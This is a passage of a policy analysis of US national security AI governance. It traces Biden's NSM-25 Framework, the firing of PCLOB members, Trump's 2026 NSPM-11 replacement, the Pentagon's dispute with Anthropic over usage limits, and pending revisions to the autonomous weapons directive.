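The Framework required agencies to consider assigning certain tasks to oversight officials, including making sure that the agency could investigate complaints about its AI and correct what had gone wrong. But agencies did not have to assign these tasks, and people who do not know that AI played a part in a decision have no reason to complain about it. They would also struggle to sue. Patel and Toomey argued that notice helps people get the information they need to challenge a decision in court, although the government can still use secrecy to block the case.

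### Oversight after January 2025

There is little evidence on whether agencies complied. In July 2025 Patel wrote that all the major national security agencies had appointed Chief AI Officers. She urged agencies to release summaries of their high-impact inventories, or Congress to require it. She mentions no published count of waivers, but the count was required only once a year and the minimum practices had taken effect less than three months earlier. It is unclear whether any agency published one before President Trump rescinded the memorandum in June 2026. Patel also reported sweeping cuts to oversight staff and budgets, which weakened the internal checks the Framework relied on.

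PCLOB was in worse shape. In January 2025 Trump removed its three Democratic members, leaving the Republican Beth Williams alone on the five-seat board, according to Just Security's *"Fired" Member of U.S. Privacy Oversight Board*. Two of the three, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, challenged their removal, and Judge Reggie Walton ruled for them in May. He wrote that if the president could dismiss members at will, they would be "beholden to the very authority" they were supposed to oversee, according to The Record's *Firings of intelligence oversight board members were illegal, judge rules*.

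The board could still do some work. Williams said its staff were continuing projects that members had approved earlier, and that it could publish reports as long as one member remained. But a speaker in Tech Policy Press' *Watching the Watchers* said the board could not release its study of facial recognition at airports without a quorum. Williams seems to have been right, since Patel mentioned in July 2025 that the board had recently issued a report on that subject. However, publication now depended on one person's approval.

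In July 2025 the federal appeals court in Washington suspended Walton's order (D.C. Circuit, 2025). Al-Mateen, Shuchart and colleagues (2025) record in *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* that the court then put the case on hold because the Supreme Court had agreed to hear *Slaughter*, a dispute about a president's power to fire a member of the Federal Trade Commission. The Supreme Court sided with Trump in 2026. According to Law360's *High Court Strikes Down Presidential Firing Limits*, presidents have unlimited authority to fire members of independent agencies.

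The PCLOB case was apparently still undecided in mid-November 2026, when *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* (James, 2026) appeared. A few days later, *DC Circuit weighs Trump's takeover of two agencies after Slaughter ruling* (Birle, 2026) reported that appeals judges were considering removals from two obscure government boards, so the courts were still working out how far the Slaughter ruling reached. If it reaches PCLOB, Congress could create the board Rosen wanted and a president could remove all its members. Deeks's plan for reports to Congress is less vulnerable because a president cannot dismiss a congressional committee.

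## Common rules, competition with China and the 2026 replacement

Rosen doubted the memorandum's safeguards but welcomed its attempt to bring agencies under common processes. She wrote on the Just Security panel that security agencies had previously followed a "fragmented patchwork" of rules and procedures for AI, and may have used different data and technology. This made it hard for them to combine their systems. It also raised legal and ethical concerns, because some agencies were less transparent and accountable than others.

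### The patchwork

She returned to the subject in April 2025, when she interviewed Joshua Geltzer, a former legal adviser to the National Security Council, for the Just Security podcast episode *Trump’s AI Strategy Takes Shape*. She told him that the patchwork of AI policies was one of the things that kept her up at night. Council officials have to combine work from many agencies, and she feared that one agency's error could compound as it moved up through the process.

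Suppose the hypothetical watchlist tool misreads the sister's posts and flags her, and a separate FBI tool then flags her too because it treats a watchlist nomination as a sign of danger. A White House official sees warnings from two agencies and takes the second as confirmation of the first, although both rest on the same misread posts.

The Framework offered some protection against this by requiring agencies to assess where the data behind a high-impact use came from. But Deeks observed on the panel that the high-impact guidance would apply to each agency independently. Two agencies could therefore differ widely in how strictly they followed the same practices. The practices also did little to make one agency's software work with another's, so NSM-25 probably helped more with uneven accountability than with interoperability.

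New civilian rules prompted the podcast. OMB had just replaced M-24-10 with M-25-21, which told agencies to focus on innovation, governance and public trust. Geltzer saw a stronger push to adopt AI but much continuity in the safeguards. Agencies still had senior officials in charge of AI, and still had to test it before use and take more care with uses that OMB now also called high-impact. Rosen praised a requirement that agencies publish their AI strategies within 180 days in language the public could understand.

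Like its predecessor, M-25-21 did not cover national security. Rosen thought security agencies should potentially follow much of it anyway. She said NSM-25, which applied to those agencies, was still in place "for now".

### Winning the century

Rosen also objected to how the administration presented the policy. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, launched the memorandum with a speech at the National Defense University, a military college in Washington. She found the speech as revealing as the memorandum and heard it as more a call to action than a call for restraint, from a government that still believed it must "win the competition for the 21st century". She argued that this framing would not help build bridges to China and the rest of the world, and that without them global governance of AI would remain an aspiration.

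She also thought it left little room for humility. She recalled "that other fateful speech" at the same university more than a decade earlier, when Americans had believed they could bend new technologies to their will without giving up their values. She did not name the speaker or the technology, but she probably meant President Barack Obama's May 2013 speech, which fits the place, date and theme. In it, he defended drone strikes on terrorism suspects and described limits on them. If so, she was warning that officials can sincerely announce limits on a new weapon and still overestimate their control over how the government will use it.

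Her claim about China is harder to assess because she gives no example of competitive language spoiling a negotiation. Rivals do sometimes agree on limits. On 16 November 2024, about three weeks after the panel, Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed at a meeting in Peru that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Patel read Sullivan's speech more hopefully, saying he had acknowledged a pressing need to tackle the risks to rights and democratic values.

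The nuclear agreement was an easy case, however, since neither country had much to gain from letting software start a nuclear war. Rosen's argument is more convincing for limits that would mean giving up a military advantage, such as restrictions on AI that finds targets faster than people can. If a government says it must win, its rival has reason to doubt that it would keep to those limits.

Chengeta wanted firmer commitments and proposed a framework convention on military AI, with separate binding protocols for particular technologies such as autonomous weapons. He also objected to the content of the non-binding Political Declaration on military AI, which the memorandum endorsed. The declaration deals only with international humanitarian law, the rules for conduct in war, and not with human rights law. For example, it asks states to "minimize unintended bias", whereas Chengeta argued that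 human rights law obliges them to eliminate discrimination, intended or not. His treaties would be worth more than declarations if states signed them, but Rosen's worry about China applies even more strongly to treaties, because states need more trust to accept binding limits.

Drexel thought the United States already talked too much about norms and risks. China was presenting itself to poorer countries as a partner that would build skills, infrastructure and working systems, and he expected this to give it more influence over standards. A government that needs data centres and trained engineers may care less about the tone of a speech in Washington than about who offers to help. Drexel also questioned the memorandum's emphasis on frontier models, since many of the most important military uses of AI up to 2024 had little to do with them.

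Hendrix doubted that the government could win anything by itself. Biden's memorandum noted that recent advances in AI had happened mostly outside government. Hendrix read this as a possible admission that the United States depended on a handful of companies for any advantage it had. He described the government as "a facilitator, a coordinator, and a customer".

In early 2026, a dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic showed what this dependence could mean. *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, a pair of Council on Foreign Relations commentaries by Nguyen and Horowitz, traces the dispute to two limits in Anthropic's contract. The company refused to let the Pentagon use its model in lethal autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance inside the United States. The Pentagon, which wanted to use the model for "all lawful purposes", designated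 Anthropic a supply-chain risk and turned to other suppliers. The dispute supported Hendrix's point that a company could obstruct the government, but it also showed that the government could retaliate.

### From review to repeal

Patel and Pugh had warned that NSM-25 might not last. Patel called this "the elephant in the room", as the presidential election was less than two weeks away. Pugh noted that calls for repeal had already begun, although he thought both parties recognized the need to use AI for national security and the danger of misuse.

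On his first day back in office, in January 2025, Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI. Geltzer told Rosen that Trump had also started a review of the policies that flowed from it, presumably including NSM-25. The memorandum stayed in force until 5 June 2026, when Trump rescinded it "and associated guidance", a phrase that almost certainly covers the Framework.

The White House also complained of bureaucracy and blamed previous administrations for making agencies dependent on single suppliers. It pointed out that competitors were using military AI with little regard for human oversight or civil liberties, much as Pugh had argued about China. Geltzer had told Rosen that officials are more willing to try a new tool when a clear standard defines responsible use, which is a reason to doubt that safeguards slow adoption. Neither the White House nor Geltzer offered figures to show how much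 time the rules added or saved.

The White House organized NSPM-11 around four pillars:

- **Adoption.** Agencies must remove unnecessary barriers and make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff "without delay".
- **Adaptation.** They should use commercial or open-source AI from a range of suppliers, and customize or build their own where commercial products do not suit the work.
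- **Assurance.** AI must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. "Controllable" means that people can monitor a system and correct it.
- **Accountability.** Agencies must not develop or use AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias, or conduct unauthorized or unlawful surveillance. Commanders, directors and agency heads answer for this at every level.

Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a decisive shift in priority from governance to speed. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official and one of the two Council on Foreign Relations experts, sees more continuity than change. He points out that both presidents made humans in the chain of command responsible for military AI. Biden had also pressed agencies to adopt AI quickly, so Horowitz has a good case about the general aims, but the detailed rules differ much more.

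| | NSM-25 and the Framework | NSPM-11 |
|---|---|---|
| Bans | Nine, most with qualifying words | Censorship, ideological bias, and unauthorized or unlawful surveillance |
| High-impact uses | Twelve minimum practices | No such category; security and functionality testing for AI systems generally |
| What a waiver allowed | Skipping a practice for a particular system, for up to a year, renewable | Keeping a contract that the agency would otherwise have to end, for up to a year |
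| Who learned of a waiver | The national security adviser within three days; officials outside the agency and the public through annual reports, in less detail | Two White House advisers within 30 days |
| Outside review | No mandatory board; some information for Congress under an older law | None |

The new bans are broad but vague. The surveillance ban mostly repeats existing limits, because it covers only unauthorized or unlawful surveillance. The censorship ban is firmer than Biden's equivalent in one respect, because it omits the word "unlawfully". The White House did not define "ideological bias", so officials could disagree about whether adjusting a watchlist tool to make fewer mistakes about a religious minority would remove such bias or introduce it.

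The hypothetical watchlist tool would face fewer requirements under NSPM-11. Ranking travellers by their political posts is not obviously censorship, and the agency could argue that collecting public posts was lawful. The agency would have to show that the tool was secure and worked as required. But NSPM-11 itself would not require it to weigh the tool's benefits against its risks, enter the tool in an inventory or check for discriminatory errors, so the Chief AI Officer would not need to waive the bias check.

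The Framework's ban on removing humans from decisions about nuclear weapons also ended. Other nuclear policies may still require human involvement, but NSPM-11 does not mention the subject.

The privacy group EPIC makes a similar complaint in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), arguing that NSPM-11 pays "lip service" to rights and gives agencies little information on how to protect them. EPIC also objects that the memorandum refers to the privacy and civil liberties of "American citizens", since the law protects many noncitizens too. A president cannot remove those protections by leaving noncitizens out of a memorandum, and the same passage separately requires agencies to respect the Constitution. The wording could still influence which complaints officials take seriously. The Framework had applied some of its protections to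 permanent residents and people going through the immigration system.

The White House did some of what Rosen had wanted on interoperability. It told agencies to share AI technology where possible and to test whether their systems worked together. Defence and intelligence officials had 120 days to start joint exchanges of data and models and to submit standard testing methods. But a flaw in a shared model can mislead every agency that uses it, and the errors would be harder to notice because they would match.

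The White House did less to advance Rosen's hope of agreement with other countries. NSPM-11 has no programme for promoting international norms. It asks the State Department for a strategy to work with allies against threats from foreign AI, and promises a "decisive and enduring AI advantage against any and all adversaries". Rosen's argument against Sullivan's language would apply at least as strongly to that promise.

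### The rules still to come

EPIC's criticism leaves out an order that could restore some of the safeguards. The White House gave OMB and the Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body, 90 days to issue a new policy on governing AI in national security systems. The policy was to be as consistent as possible with civilian rules such as M-25-21, "to the extent appropriate". Rosen suggested something similar in the podcast. If the drafters followed M-25-21 closely, the high-impact category and some testing requirements would return. But "to the extent appropriate" allowed them to leave out whatever they thought unsuitable for secret work.

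The deadline was 3 September 2026, and it is unclear whether the policy has appeared. Trump rescinded the old rules before anyone had written the new ones, so for at least some time agencies again had none in common. They may have kept following their own policies, since the White House told them to update those once the new guidance was out. The White House also ordered a classified annex within the same 90 days, so outsiders may never see some of the replacement.

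The Pentagon also had until 3 September to revise Directive 3000.09. The directive dates from 2012, and according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the Pentagon last updated it in January 2023. Trump also ordered annual reviews, which CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes are the directive's first fixed revision cycle. The law firm Crowell warned in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) that the update could radically change the American approach to AI in war. Horowitz was calmer, saying that people had expected an update anyway and that everything depended on its substance.

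One difficulty is deciding what the directive should cover. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* for updating the existing definitions rather than replacing them. CSIS wants to treat the "kill chain", the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system in its own right. That would be a substantial change because software that recommends targets could then fall under the weapons policy even if a separate, human-operated weapon fired the shot.

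NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a defence official as saying that under Directive 3000.09 a human operator "has always been in the loop". The directive's 2023 text is less strict, requiring only that people be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This could allow a commander to activate a weapon that then selects its own targets.

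By early December 2026 there was still no clear sign of a revised directive, although the Pentagon was moving ahead with the weapons. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that a new command for drones and other unmanned systems is due to begin operating by 1 October 2027. The officials planning it want Congress to grant it special powers, but wrote that the defence secretary can delegate existing ones if Congress does not.

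Written rules do not guarantee compliance. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) describes an October report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress. Officials told the auditors that Pentagon AI projects did not always closely follow the department's guidelines. The surveyed projects included weapons that recognize targets. This is the kind of information Rosen wanted an outside body to obtain, and it reached the public because the auditors did not work for the Pentagon.

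### Who sets the limits

Anthropic's contract terms had been another outside check, although a private company chose them without voters' approval. NSPM-11 requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or materially modify an AI system they rely on without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must also end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies whose conduct repeatedly conflicts with the new policies. The Council on Foreign Relations' introduction to the two commentaries interprets this as referring to companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their technology. NSPM-11's wording is less specific, which gives agencies considerable discretion and suppliers a reason to be cautious.

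A ban on remote shutdowns is clearly justified, since a contract dispute should not deprive soldiers of a system in the middle of a battle. That does not mean a supplier should have no say in what the system is used for. Vinh Nguyen, who was the National Security Agency's first chief responsible AI officer, thinks the White House settled who controls an AI system once it is in use, but not whether the company, the executive branch, the courts or Congress decides what the government may lawfully do with it.

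Nguyen is otherwise fairly positive about NSPM-11, which he reads as an attempt to combine speed with the ability to check AI that the government did not build. Horowitz approves of much of the text but doubts that people will trust this White House to carry it out, given its view of executive power. He also asks how the United States would benefit from losing the technology and talent of a leading AI company.

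Both want Congress involved. Nguyen proposes writing the main safeguards, including the ban on unlawful domestic surveillance and the revised weapons rules, into defence and intelligence legislation that would also fund independent evaluation. A Senate panel has since approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, according to Arms Control Today. If such rules became law, a president could not rescind them by memorandum, though Horowitz notes growing concern that parts of the administration might not feel bound by what Congress decides.
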